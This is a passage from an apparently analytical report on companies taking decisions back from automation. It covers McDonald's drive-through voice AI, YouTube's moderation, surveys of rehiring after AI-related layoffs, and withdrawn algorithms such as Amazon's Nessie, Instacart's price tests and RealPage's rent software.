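The union made the most difference by challenging the bank within weeks, while the 45 workers could still stay in their jobs. The bank therefore did not have to recruit or train anyone. Without the dispute, managers might have discovered the shortage only after experienced staff had left, when switching back would have cost much more.

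### McDonald's drive-throughs

McDonald's began testing software from IBM in 2021 to take orders at drive-throughs. McDonald's had worked on the technology itself before selling its laboratory to IBM, according to Restaurant Business' *McDonald's gives drive-thru voice AI another shot*. The trial reached about 100 American restaurants, fewer than 1% of the total. Customers posted videos of the software's mistakes. One customer said it had added nine sweet teas to her order. Another asked for water and vanilla ice cream and found butter and ketchup on the bill.

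The Washington Times (2024) reported that in June 2024 McDonald's told its franchisees, the independent owners who run most of its restaurants, that it would switch the system off by 26 July. This was a small exit but the simplest kind because, unlike Zillow, McDonald's gave the same job back to people, and restaurant workers took the orders again.

When McDonald's ended its trial with IBM, it said the work had given it confidence that voice ordering "will be part of our restaurants' future", according to CBS News' *McDonald's ends AI drive-thru orders*. It planned to decide on a future system by the end of 2024, but nearly two years passed before it began testing one from Google in five restaurants. ABC News' *McDonald's testing new AI ordering technology at some drive-thrus* (2026) covered that test in June 2026. By September, McDonald's had announced that it would introduce the system,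 ArchIQ, across its American restaurants from 2027.

ArchIQ's voice agent takes orders in English and Spanish, and the wider system tracks stock and weighs bags to catch missing items. PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026) reports that the agent is more than 90% accurate and that McDonald's expects it to free at least 50 hours of work per restaurant each week. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, those hours are worth $39,000 a year per restaurant, or about $530 million across McDonald's 13,600 U.S. restaurants. If McDonald's measures accuracy by the order, workers may still have to correct almost one order in ten. The savings could still justify the system, because correcting one order takes a worker much less time than handling ten.

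Other chains kept using voice AI while McDonald's waited. Checkers & Rally's, a much smaller burger company, now takes 1.1 million orders a month this way, and PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) reports that the number needing help from staff has halved since January. The Restaurant Business columnist says voice systems raise the average bill because they always suggest something extra, but warns that McDonald's could damage its reputation by appearing to replace workers. That damage would be the kind of penalty that *e* represents in the stopping rule. McDonald's evidently expects the savings and extra sales to outweigh it.

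McDonald's could safely wait because its rivals' systems were still unreliable and its own trial had covered so few restaurants that ending it hardly changed the company's costs. A chain that dropped a reliable system from every restaurant would lose far more. The two years without voice ordering therefore show that McDonald's could safely postpone automation, but not that it could do without it if automation substantially cut competitors' costs.

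### YouTube's moderators

YouTube normally uses software to find videos that may break its rules and passes many of them to human reviewers. When the pandemic began in March 2020, it sent many of those reviewers home. It could then either remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check, leaving more harmful videos online, or let the software remove more on its own, taking down some permitted videos too. YouTube explained in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) that it chose the second option. For violent extremism and child safety, it knowingly accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

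The software did what YouTube wanted. Video removals rose from 6.1 million in the first quarter of 2020 to 11.4 million in the second. According to Input, Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, said that more than half of the removed videos had no views and over 80% had fewer than ten.

YouTube removed more videos by mistake. Appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. Reinstated videos made up about 1.4% of removals, up from 0.7% in the previous quarter. The real error rate was probably higher, since few people appeal. Uploaders also had less reason to appeal than before, because YouTube had mostly stopped penalising channels for removals that no person had reviewed.

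In September 2020 Mohan told the Financial Times that YouTube was bringing more reviewers back. He said people made more nuanced decisions than software about hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation, according to Tubefilter (2020). Software still made most removals.

Of these four companies, YouTube came closest to withdrawing automation that had met its target, though it had set that target for an emergency. It already believed that human reviewers were more accurate than software, and relied on software because reviewers were unavailable. YouTube had about 10,000 reviewers, so it could hand work back as they returned without building a new workforce. It also needed their decisions to train the software. The reversal shows that a company may prefer accuracy to speed once reviewers are available again. It is weaker evidence of what a company would do with software that was both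 faster and more accurate than people.

YouTube has since relied on automation even more. It closed 12 million channels in 2025, and Creator Handbook reports that automated systems find much of the spam, fraud and impersonation behind those closures, while people handle complex cases and appeals. Mohan, by then chief executive, defended the expansion in December 2025, when creators were complaining of wrongful closures. He said AI moderation was improving "literally every week", according to PPC Land. Complaints alone evidently don't make YouTube cut back on automation, perhaps because few other sites offer creators as large an audience.

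### The four cases compared

| | Ford | Commonwealth Bank | McDonald's | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision delegated | Part of the search for quality problems | How to answer some customer calls | What a drive-through customer had ordered | Whether to remove a video, without human review |
| The failure | Costly defects remained | The bank still needed staff it had planned to cut | The system got orders wrong | Wrongful removals increased |
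| Who noticed | Executives, as quality problems persisted | Staff and their union | Customers, and McDonald's in its review | YouTube expected it, and appeals confirmed it |
| What people took back | Reviewing designs for likely faults | No known decisions, but 45 people could keep their jobs | All orders in about 100 restaurants | More of the difficult judgements |
| What stayed automated | Reprogrammed quality tools and factory vision checks | The voice bot, as far as is known | No ordering in the trial restaurants | Most removals |
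| Did automation expand again? | Yes, with more AI vision systems in factories | Unclear, though a separate chatbot was in testing | Yes, with a national rollout due from 2027 | Yes, AI was central to enforcement by 2025 |

None of the companies turned against automation. Ford and YouTube moved some judgements to people and kept software for the rest. Only McDonald's gave a whole class of decisions back to people, and it now plans to automate those decisions in far more restaurants than before. Anyone who had judged McDonald's or YouTube in the month of its reversal would have overestimated how long the change would last.

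In most of these cases, the evidence of failure came from outside the system. A voice bot's records can show how many calls it answered, but not that staff are working overtime. Drive-through customers and people whose videos were deleted could see that the software had made a mistake. Ford's drivers might not discover a defect for years, which may be one reason Ford's problems became so expensive before it changed course.

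The companies could also still find people to do the work. Commonwealth Bank's staff had not yet left, YouTube's reviewers were waiting to return, and McDonald's had workers taking orders at every restaurant outside the trial. Ford had the most trouble, taking three years to assemble a group from its former employees and its suppliers. Of the four, it came closest to the decline in human expertise that Kulveit and colleagues expect, but it acted while many engineers with decades of experience were still working or willing to come back. A company that waited until they had all retired could not have solved the problem by hiring.

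No company in the table knowingly gave up a system that earned it more than people would have. Ford and McDonald's were dissatisfied with what their software did, and the bank had misjudged how many people it needed alongside its bot. YouTube is a partial exception when judged by speed, but not by accuracy. All four cases therefore fit the view that firms take decisions back only when automation underperforms.

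### Why reversals make the news

Reporters have more to write about when a bank that automated its call centre apologises to 45 people and asks them to stay than when it carries on as planned. Suppose 1,000 companies automate their customer service and 100 of them reverse the decision. If the press covers half of the reversals but only 2% of the companies that carry on, it will publish 50 stories about reversals and 18 about the rest. Reversals would make up 74% of the stories, although only 10% of the companies had reversed.

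Companies also have reasons to keep reversals quiet. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, a firm that designs employment tests, told Bussewitz that shareholders may have loved the original cuts, so managers undo them discreetly. If four in five of the reversals in the example stayed secret, the press would cover ten, and they would make up 36% of the stories. Nobody knows how many reversals stay hidden, so readers can't correct for the bias by simply discounting the reversals they read about.

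Reporters also tend to make the reversals they find sound more complete than they are. Ford said it had added its specialists "through internal promotions or new talent", and its public statements did not say that it had dismissed engineers to make way for AI. The summary of *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back* (Bradley, 2026) says Ford fired many of its engineers in favour of AI, and the headline of *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs* (Ziegler, 2026) repeats the claim. Rosenholtz updated the story and headline of *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* after Ford sent a statement to the car website Motor1. The article still says Ford "rehired" 350 engineers, and adds that they have come back temporarily to train their own replacements, which Ford did not say.

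Articles that gather several cases can introduce further errors. The American Bazaar's *Companies reverse AI-driven layoffs as human workers return* (2026) reports that Commonwealth Bank's bot struggled with enquiries, which caused more calls. Neither the bank nor the union gave that explanation when the bank reversed the cuts. The same article includes IBM, which announced plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States but kept the AI agent that answers its employees' questions about pay, leave and other personnel matters. Illingworth's *The Work AI Handed Back* (2026) reports that the agent now answers 94% of these questions without human help.

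These habits should make it easier to find a company that gave up a system it knew to be better than people, because that would be more surprising than any of the reversals here. That company's chief executive would have an unusual story to tell customers, but might not want to tell shareholders how much profit the company had given up. Saying that the system had disappointed would be safer, and outsiders would then count the case as another failure of automation.

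## Surveys of how often firms reverse automation

Anonymous surveys can reach firms whose reversals stay out of the news, because managers may admit to a failed automation project that they would never tell a reporter about. But the reversal rates published in 2026 range from one in five to nine in ten, partly because the surveys count different events.

A firm takes decisions back from software when it cancels a pilot, as McDonald's did with IBM's ordering software, or stops a system that has become part of its normal work. The surveys that the press quotes most often measure rehiring and regret instead. A firm can rehire for a job it cut while the software keeps running, and its managers can regret the cut without acting on it. In the table, the figures for SHL and for Robert Half, a recruitment firm, come from *'AI rebounding'* (Hong, 2026), those for Careerminds from People Matters, and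 those for Forrester from *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced, and paying them less* (Stan, 2026).

| Sponsor | What it sells | Whom the percentage covers | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHL | Employment tests | Employed adults in the US | AI replaced them, then their employer asked them back | 19% |
| Robert Half | Recruitment | US hiring managers whose firms cut jobs because of AI | The firm reinstated the same or similar jobs | 32% |
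| Careerminds | Services for firms making layoffs | HR leaders whose firms cut jobs because of AI | The firm refilled at least a quarter of those jobs | 68% |
| Forrester | Research and advice | Employers that cut jobs because of AI | They regret it | 55% |

All four sponsors benefit if reversals look common. Careerminds recommended its own workforce-planning product in the announcement of its results, which Innovative Human Capital reproduces. This incentive gives the sponsors a reason to ask about regret and rehiring rather than about automation that went well, though it doesn't make their numbers wrong.

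### Workers who say AI replaced them

The research firm Propeller Insights ran SHL's survey online in June and July 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026). The firm questioned 1,029 employed adults in the United States and 1,007 in Britain. The share was 13% in Britain and 16% across both countries.

In the headline of Hong's article, the American figure of 19% is a share of the workers whom AI replaced, which would mean employers never asked four in five of them back. In the text, it is a share of all respondents. Only people who have lost a job can be asked back to it, so this reading would mean that at least 19% of employed Americans had lost a job to AI, which is much stranger.

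About 160 million Americans have jobs, so 19% of them is roughly 30 million people. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements, found that employers cited AI for about 176,000 job cuts between the start of 2025 and October 2026. Many cuts go unannounced, but hardly enough to account for the difference.

A survey by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, which he described in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026), also casts doubt on SHL's figure. In the summer of 2026, the polling company YouGov asked 1,250 employed American adults whether they had lost a job due to AI since 2023, for example because AI had automated their tasks. About 3% said yes. SHL found six times as many people whom employers had replaced and then wanted back. Both surveys left out people who were still unemployed, so their absence can't explain the difference.

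The results may differ because the surveys asked different questions. According to SmarterArticles, SHL counted people who had been "laid off or replaced by AI", which could include people laid off for other reasons and people who moved to another team when software took over their tasks. Careless answers also distort estimates of rare events, since a few people ticking the wrong box can outnumber those who had the experience. SHL's survey is reasonable evidence that employers ask people back, but the 19% rate is not believable.

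An even larger SHL figure, 52%, counts everyone who had encountered such a reversal in any form, including by hearing about it, so it could include people who had only read about Ford's engineers.

### Employers that refilled the jobs they cut

Robert Half's 32% is more useful because its denominator excludes firms that never cut jobs. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (June 2026) reported an earlier Robert Half figure of 29%, from a survey of 2,000 hiring managers, with the highest rates in finance (44%), human resources (35%) and technology (32%). TechSpot describes the 29% as a share of the companies surveyed, which could include companies that had made no cuts, so the two figures don't establish that reversals became more common.

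Only some of the managers' reasons for reinstating jobs concern poor software. In the July survey, 40% said the work needed institutional knowledge or context that AI couldn't replace, and 38% said it needed more human oversight than expected. But 39% cited growing demand, which, as in the Klarna arithmetic, can require more people even when the software works well. In a similar list in Human Resources Director's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?*, 37% of employers said teams had not fully or consistently adopted the tools. Those firms may have brought people back before learning how well the software worked.

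Careerminds found more than twice as many reversals as Robert Half, although it set a stricter test. Robert Half could count a firm that refilled one job out of 20, whereas the 68% in the Careerminds survey had refilled at least a quarter. More than half of the HR leaders also said they had rehired within six months. Careerminds surveyed only people who had made layoffs in the previous year, so its 600 respondents may have worked at firms that hire and fire quickly. The survey would also have missed many reversals of older cuts.

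According to Human Resources Director's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts*, 21.4% of Careerminds' respondents said AI had fully replaced the roles with no operational issues, and 66.1% said it had successfully replaced only some of them. At most of these firms, then, AI took over part of the work and presumably continued to do it after people came back.

Regret is an even weaker sign that a firm reversed its automation. CPA Practice Advisor's *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs, New Survey Finds* (2026) also draws on Careerminds' survey of 600 HR leaders. If nine in ten regretted the layoffs and 21% had no operational issues, at least one in ten regretted layoffs that caused no such issues. These leaders may have regretted how they treated people, or the effect on those who stayed.

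Some of these cuts may also have had little to do with AI. Forrester's *Predictions 2026* mentions "AI-washing", which means blaming AI for layoffs that a firm wanted for other reasons. When such a firm hires again, it is reversing an ordinary layoff rather than taking decisions back from an algorithm.

Few firms have made AI-related job cuts that they could reverse. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a U.S. Census Bureau working paper, found employment decreases related to AI in only 2% of firms. If 32% of those firms later reinstated jobs, that would be about six firms in every thousand. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 80% of firms reported no effect of AI on either employment or productivity over three years. Even in customer service, where chatbots are common, only 20% of the 321 leaders Gartner surveyed in October 2025 had reduced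 staff because of AI, according to TechSpot.

Rehiring does not seem to have offset the cuts. S&P Global puts AI's net effect on employment over the past year at −5 points, after a neutral to slightly positive result in its previous report.

Personnel records avoid some of the problems of asking managers. Visier, which analyses such records, found a steady rise in rehiring among 2.4 million workers at 142 companies. But the records don't show why workers were rehired, and Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) reports that the cause of the rise was hard to identify.

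### Forecasts that circulate as findings

Forrester expects firms to reverse half of the layoffs they attribute to AI. Gartner predicts that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027. The new jobs may have different titles, according to Human Resources Director's *When AI redundancies backfire*. *AI rebounding will cost more* (Tilo, 2026) reports another Gartner forecast that employers will need to rehire 30% of the employees AI displaced.

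These forecasts concern layoffs, companies and employees respectively, so they can't be averaged or used to check one another. Suppose ten companies each cut 100 jobs and five of them later rehire ten people each. Half the companies have rehired, but they have refilled only 5% of the jobs. None of these forecasts is evidence that the rehiring has happened.

### Firms that stop using AI

The best data on how often firms stop using AI come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which is not run by a company selling recruitment services. In *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024) analysed about 164,500 responses from September 2023 to February 2024. The Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks, and whether they expected to do so in the next six months.

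| Use at the time | Expected to use AI | Did not expect to | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI | 67.9% | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Not using AI | 3.3% | 80.0% | 16.7% |

Four times as many firms expected to start using AI as expected to stop. About one user in seven expected to stop and one non-user in 30 expected to start, but only about 5% of firms used AI then, so the expected stoppers made up 0.7% of all firms and the expected starters 2.8%. The firms that expected to stop had 22 employees on average, compared with 34 for all users.

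These are intentions, and firms were not very good at predicting their own use of AI at the time. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a paper from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares firms' predictions with what they later reported. According to TechInformed, firms' answers in the third quarter of 2023 implied that AI use would rise by more than 25% within six months, but it rose by 14%. Either fewer firms started using AI than had planned to, or more stopped than had expected to. Predictions have since improved. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026.

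In the summer of 2025, AI use among firms with more than 250 employees fell from nearly 14% to under 12% in about two months. Wilkins, in *Data Shows That AI Use Is Now Declining at Large Companies*, took this widely reported fall as a sign of a major slowdown. But a net fall doesn't show what share of large firms stopped using AI, because some firms may have started over the same period. A drop of two percentage points could mean that 2% stopped and none started, or that 5% stopped and 3% started.

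The question's wording was also a problem. ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* pointed out that a business using AI for customer service or administration might not think of this as producing goods or services. The Census Bureau changed the question in November 2025 to cover "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026), so later figures can't show whether the summer's fall continued. Under the new wording, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026.

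The survey could in principle measure how many firms stop using AI, because it covers the same businesses every 12 weeks. But small reporting errors would greatly distort the result. Suppose 50 firms in 1,000 use AI, and 2% of the other 950 wrongly say they do. If those 19 firms answer correctly next time, 19 of the 69 apparent users, or 28%, will seem to have stopped, although none did.

A firm can also stop using AI without revocation if it never delegated a decision to it, as when a shop owner stops drafting advertisements with a chatbot. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 66% of users rely on AI only to assist with tasks.

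The Census question also doesn't distinguish a pilot from a working system. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) comes closer by surveying software engineers, managers and compliance staff about AI systems their organisations had abandoned, and at what stage. It also covered systems that went ahead although the respondent thought the organisation should have dropped them. Those cases, which a list of exits would leave out, show firms persisting when an insider saw reasons to stop. The survey gathered examples rather than a representative sample, so it can't show how often firms abandon systems or persist despite such objections. A project dropped during development has also usually not taken over any decisions yet.

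### What it costs to bring people back

SHL also asked workers what they would want before returning to an employer that had replaced them. The most common answer was a substantial pay rise (51%), followed by written guarantees of job security (42%) and openness about how the firm would use AI in the role (40%). Among Americans, 30% wanted an apology or acknowledgement from the firm's leaders. Only 8% said they would not return under any circumstances.

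The pay rise would probably cost firms the most, because it recurs every year. Suppose a firm brings back 50 people who used to earn $60,000, pays them 20% more, and spends $10,000 on recruiting and retraining each of them. The recruitment and retraining cost $500,000 once. The extra pay costs $600,000 a year, which is worth $6 million today at an interest rate of 10%. In the stopping rule, the extra pay lowers *h*, the yearly profit with people, rather than raising *s*, the one-off cost. An estimate of switching costs that covered only severance and hiring would omit the extra pay.

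Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, told Bussewitz that returning workers should seek a one-year renewable contract with a buyout clause. The clause costs the firm little if it keeps the worker, but makes automating the job again more expensive, so a firm that expects better software next year would be reluctant to agree.

Workers don't always get what they ask for. SHL's respondents all had jobs, which put them in a stronger position than people still looking for work, and some would surely settle for less. Lucy Beaumont of SHL told Bussewitz that many people don't want to go back to a firm that laid them off. If she is right, most of these reluctant workers would still return for the right offer, since only 8% would refuse outright.

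Employers may also avoid the demand by hiring someone else. According to SmarterArticles, Forrester expects the jobs to return "offshore or at lower wages", whereas Gartner expects rehiring to cost more. Both could be right about different jobs. A firm can move routine enquiries to a cheaper country, but if it is rehiring because it lost institutional knowledge, as many managers told Robert Half, the people with that knowledge can ask for higher pay.

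### The missing comparison

None of these surveys measures whether firms also take decisions back from systems that do better than people. The closest evidence would be the number of Careerminds' respondents who reported no operational issues but rehired anyway. Even that number would not show that the systems did better than people, because software can run smoothly and still earn a firm less than its former staff did.

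Even an accurate overall rate of reversal doesn't show whether the systems firms gave up had done better or worse than people would have. Suppose 100 firms automate some work, and 32 of them later give it back to people. Forty of the 100 systems had earned less than people would have, and 60 had earned more. All 32 abandoned systems might be among the 40 that earned less. Or 20 might be among those 40 and 12 among the 60 that earned more, in which case a fifth of the firms with better software gave it up. A survey that asked only whether firms had reversed would report 32% in both cases.

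## Algorithms withdrawn although they appeared to work

One firm that knowingly withdrew a profitable system would be better evidence about revocation than many that dropped failing ones. Amazon, Instacart, RealPage and Facebook come closest. Each was under pressure from regulators, courts or the public when it stopped or changed software that seemed to work. The penalty *e* in the stopping rule represents that pressure.

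### How campaigns bring an algorithm down

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns to make organisations give up an algorithm. It defines abandonment as a decision to stop developing, deploying or using a system because of the harm it does or might do. This excludes firms that drop software only because it costs too much, so the study is a good place to look for systems that worked.

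The researchers began with cases they knew from earlier research, then went through every incident posted before 2024 in three databases of harm caused by algorithms. They consulted experts, including an anti-surveillance advocacy group, and ran extra searches for cases outside the United States and Europe. They chose 40 cases from many fields, each with enough public documents to build a timeline, and stopped adding cases when they no longer found new themes.

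Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems by the time the researchers wrote. That 60% probably overstates how often campaigns succeed, because successful campaigns are likely to get more press coverage than failed ones. The researchers also counted a system as abandoned if even one of its users had dropped it. PredPol, which predicts where crimes will happen, counts as abandoned because the Los Angeles police stopped using it, although dozens of other American cities had contracts with the company.

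Johnson and colleagues divide the process that can lead to an algorithm's abandonment into six phases, which can overlap or repeat. In discovery, people learn that the system exists or does harm. In diagnosis, critics gather evidence, and in dissemination they spread it. Dialogue is the exchange between the critics and the system's owner, and it leads to the fifth phase, a decision to repair, keep or abandon the system. The last phase, death, covers what happens afterwards, such as whether anyone corrects the algorithm's past decisions, though usually nobody does.

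An organisation can go from defending an algorithm to withdrawing it within days. In May 2023 NPR reported that the National Eating Disorders Association, a charity, had fired its helpline staff and planned to direct people to a chatbot called Tessa. Five days later an activist posted screenshots in which Tessa gave advice, such as counting calories, that could trigger an eating disorder. A vice-president of the charity accused her of lying, then retracted the accusation. Two days after the post, the charity announced that it would shut Tessa down.

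Other campaigns took years, and the researchers identify seven factors that seem to explain the difference. Systems were withdrawn faster if the people they affected were also their users, because users knew about the algorithm and could complain or leave. Public notice, access for outside testers and press coverage also helped. Critics also succeeded sooner when they knew what the owner hoped to gain, because they could attack that aim directly. New laws banning a type of algorithm worked faster than lawsuits under existing laws. Lawyers in Idaho, for example, spent 2,000 hours, and over $40,000 on experts, to overturn the use of software that set disabled people's care budgets.

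The remaining factor is how much else depends on the system. A firm can shut down a chatbot overnight, but when courts struck down software that decided who was eligible for home care, officials had to improvise a new process and train people to do the assessments. In the stopping rule, this dependence raises the switching cost, *s*. The researchers identified these factors by reading and comparing timelines, without statistical tests, so their study doesn't measure how much each one matters.

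### Firms and public bodies

Most of the 40 systems belonged to governments, police forces and other public bodies. They include some of the clearest examples of people resuming decisions that an algorithm had been making. In 2020, a week after students received their results, British exam boards cancelled the grades an algorithm had assigned and used teachers' assessments instead. But a police force or a state health department doesn't lose customers when it gives up software that others keep, so we can learn little from its experience about whether a company could do the same without losing business.

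Only about 11 of the systems clearly belonged to firms. The firms gave up at least six of them, and none of those six was an obvious source of profit. Microsoft, Meta and the Korean start-up Scatter Lab each withdrew a chatbot or language model that had been public for less than a month. Twitter stopped using an algorithm that cropped users' pictures. Amazon disbanded a team that was building software to screen job applicants, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid switched off the face recognition it had used to watch customers in more than 200 stores.

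Firms kept the systems that affected profit most directly. When the study appeared, landlords were still using RealPage's software to set rents, and families were suing UnitedHealth, an American insurer, alleging that its software had cut off payment for patients' care too early. Eleven cases are too few to prove anything, but sceptics would predict this pattern.

Owners abandoned most of the 24 systems without a law or court requiring it. Few explained why, and those that did usually mentioned the harm. Johnson and colleagues saw only public documents, and they suspect that organisations also had reasons they didn't announce, such as shareholder pressure or financial projections. Some withdrawals that look ethically motivated may therefore have happened because the systems didn't make money.

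Abandoned software can also come back under another name, which the researchers call reincarnation, so one customer's exit may have little effect on the supplier. A month after the Los Angeles police dropped PredPol, the company renamed itself Geolitica. In 2023 SoundThinking, another police technology firm, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property, and it still maintains versions of the software.

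### Amazon's Project Nessie

The best evidence that a withdrawn system made money concerns Project Nessie, an algorithm that Amazon used to set prices for some of the goods it sells itself. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, sued Amazon in September 2023. The FTC (2023) alleges in its complaint that Amazon first ran experiments in the early 2010s and found that other online shops often matched its price increases. Nessie predicted which products this would happen for and raised Amazon's prices on those. If the competitor matched the increase, Amazon kept the higher price.

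Amazon's price could be the highest for a while before competitors followed. Amazon decided that this risk was worth taking if they followed at least 20% of the time. A hypothetical example shows how such a low rate could be profitable. Suppose Amazon offers 100 products at $20 each, sells 100 units of each per week, and makes $2 per unit. It raises all the prices to $22. For 20 products the competitor follows, and Amazon sells 95 units of each per week at a profit of $4 per unit, so it earns $380 per product instead of $200. For the other 80 the competitor doesn't follow. Amazon sells only 40 units of each that week, earns $160 per product instead of $200, and returns to the old price. The failed increases cost Amazon $3,200 once, while the successful ones add $3,600 every week.

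The FTC says Amazon calculated that Nessie produced an extra profit of $363 million in 2015, $334 million in 2018, and more than $1 billion from 2016 to 2018. A company's private estimates are better evidence than most of what firms announce, but they aren't recorded profits, and the FTC chose which ones to quote. In April 2018, customers spent almost $194 million on items that Nessie had priced. If every month that year had been the same, the extra profit would have been about 14 cents per dollar of those sales. That seems high for a tool that Amazon didn't want shoppers to notice, so April may have been a quiet month, or Amazon may have counted later sales at prices that stayed high.

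Nessie was also easy to switch off. The FTC says Amazon turned it on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019, including turning it off before the holiday season, when the press and customers pay more attention to prices. After the 2016 holidays, Amazon ran Nessie on twice as many products as before to make up for the profit it had missed. In 2019, with the FTC investigating, Amazon paused it again. In January 2022 the head of its stores business, Doug Herrington, asked about bringing back "[o]ur old friend Nessie", perhaps with new targeting.

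Amazon gives a different account. Its spokesperson Tim Doyle told GeekWire that Nessie was meant to stop Amazon's price matching from driving prices unsustainably low. He said that it ran for a few years on some products "but didn't work as intended, so we scrapped it several years ago". If that is right, Nessie belongs with the algorithms withdrawn after they failed. Nessie could have failed at the purpose Doyle describes and still made $1 billion, but it would be strange for a company to scrap a system that made that much for that reason.

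No court has decided between the two accounts. In 2024 the judge, John Chun, let the FTC's claim about Nessie proceed, GeekWire reported. Like the early ruling against Zillow, this did not establish that the allegations were true. In March 2025, Law360 reported that New Jersey and Pennsylvania had permanently lost their own state-law claims over the project. Chun will hear the case without a jury, and Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, gives the starting date as 29 March 2027. Amazon and the FTC have argued about whether to keep that date, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*.

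If the FTC is right, Amazon behaved much as the stopping rule predicts. It switched Nessie off when attention made the penalty large and back on when the attention passed. The 2019 pause lasted longer because the scrutiny continued for longer. Herrington's question suggests that some managers still considered the pause temporary after more than two years.

Nessie had also become less important to Amazon by the time the company gave it up in 2019. Amazon's operating profit grew from about $2.2 billion in 2015 to $12.4 billion in 2018, so Nessie's share of that profit fell from about 16% to under 3%, based on the FTC's figures.

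When Amazon paused Nessie, the goods went back to Amazon's usual pricing algorithm, which copies competitors' prices to the penny. Amazon therefore never had to find out what it would earn if people set the prices.

### Instacart's price tests

Instacart delivers groceries from other companies' stores. Some of those retailers used Instacart's Eversight software to run price tests, in which shoppers saw different prices for the same item at the same store. These tests can show a retailer how many sales it would lose by charging more. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and two progressive advocacy groups published an experiment in which Instacart offered nearly three-quarters of grocery items at more than one price (Fortune, 2025).

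Instacart gave way within weeks, announcing on 22 December that it was ending all item price tests immediately and that two families buying the same items from the same store at the same time would now see the same prices. It insisted the tests had never used personal data or responded to supply and demand, but conceded they "missed the mark for some customers".

By then, politicians had proposed a new federal law to ban some kinds of individualised pricing, and the FTC was reportedly investigating, according to Consumer Reports. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, claimed credit for the decision in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Statement After Instacart Ended All Item Price Tests*. FOX 7 Austin's *Instacart ending price test program after backlash* (2025) reported that Instacart had also just agreed to refund customers $60 million in a separate FTC case about delivery and service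 fees. That case gave the company another reason to avoid a dispute about prices.

Instacart's statement gives no figure for what the tests earned. Only a small number of retailers took part, and they set the prices, so much of any gain would have gone to them. Instacart needs shoppers to trust it whichever shop they buy from, and it could lose far more from a reputation for unfair prices than it earned from the testing service. Ending the tests looks like good business even for a firm that cared only about profit.

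The tests stopped only on Instacart. Instacart's statement doesn't bar retailers from using Eversight elsewhere, and they can still set different prices at different stores and offer promotions through Instacart. They also keep what they learned from the tests about how much shoppers will pay. No rule required Instacart's competitors to do the same, but they would struggle to take its customers by charging some shoppers more than others, so Instacart could safely stop before they did.

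### RealPage's rent-setting software

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department accused it of using private information from many landlords to help them keep rents high instead of competing. There is some evidence that the software made landlords money. According to ProPublica, prosecutors said one landlord began raising rents within a week of adopting it and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months.

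That landlord may have been unusual, and rents may have been rising nearby as well. But landlords kept paying for the software, and Johnson and colleagues note that they valued it partly because it took the decision away from staff. Leasing agents supposedly had "too much empathy" to raise rents. If so, *a* exceeded *h* because empathy kept staff from raising rents, not because they were worse at judging what tenants would pay.

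In November 2025 RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement. According to the Justice Department (2025), the software may no longer use non-public data from competing properties to recommend a rent for a particular flat, with limited exceptions. RealPage may train the underlying models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from leases still in force. RealPage also agreed to stop surveying landlords for such data, as ProPublica reported, and to accept an independent monitor. A later Justice Department document refers to the judgment as entered, so the court seems to have approved it.

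The settlement changed the data the software uses, but it did not return rent-setting to people, and landlords can still follow the recommendations. RealPage denied wrongdoing and presented the deal as official approval of changes it had already made or planned. Companies rarely describe the loss of something valuable that way, though RealPage would want to reassure its customers even if the loss were serious.

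The two sides also disagree about the effect of the private data. According to Fortune (2025), RealPage's lawyer, Stephen Weissman, said the data had led to lower rents and fewer empty flats because they included the rents tenants really paid, which are usually lower than advertised rents. The prosecutors worried that landlords who share such data and follow advice based on it have less reason to undercut each other. Both effects are possible. If the prosecutors are right, rents in buildings that use the software should now grow more slowly than they would have otherwise, and the difference would measure what RealPage's customers gave up.

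RealPage's competitors and customers face nearly the same rules. More than two dozen property managers had reached settlements by November 2025. Greystar, one of the largest landlords involved, agreed to stop sharing sensitive information with its rivals, and a judge approved its deal in March 2026 (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*). The landlord LivCor settled with nine states for $7 million (MLex, 2026, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*). The Justice Department also put limits on one landlord's own pricing software, which stops that landlord from using it to get around the RealPage settlement. San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis went further and moved to stop landlords from using such algorithms to set rents.

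### Facebook's face recognition

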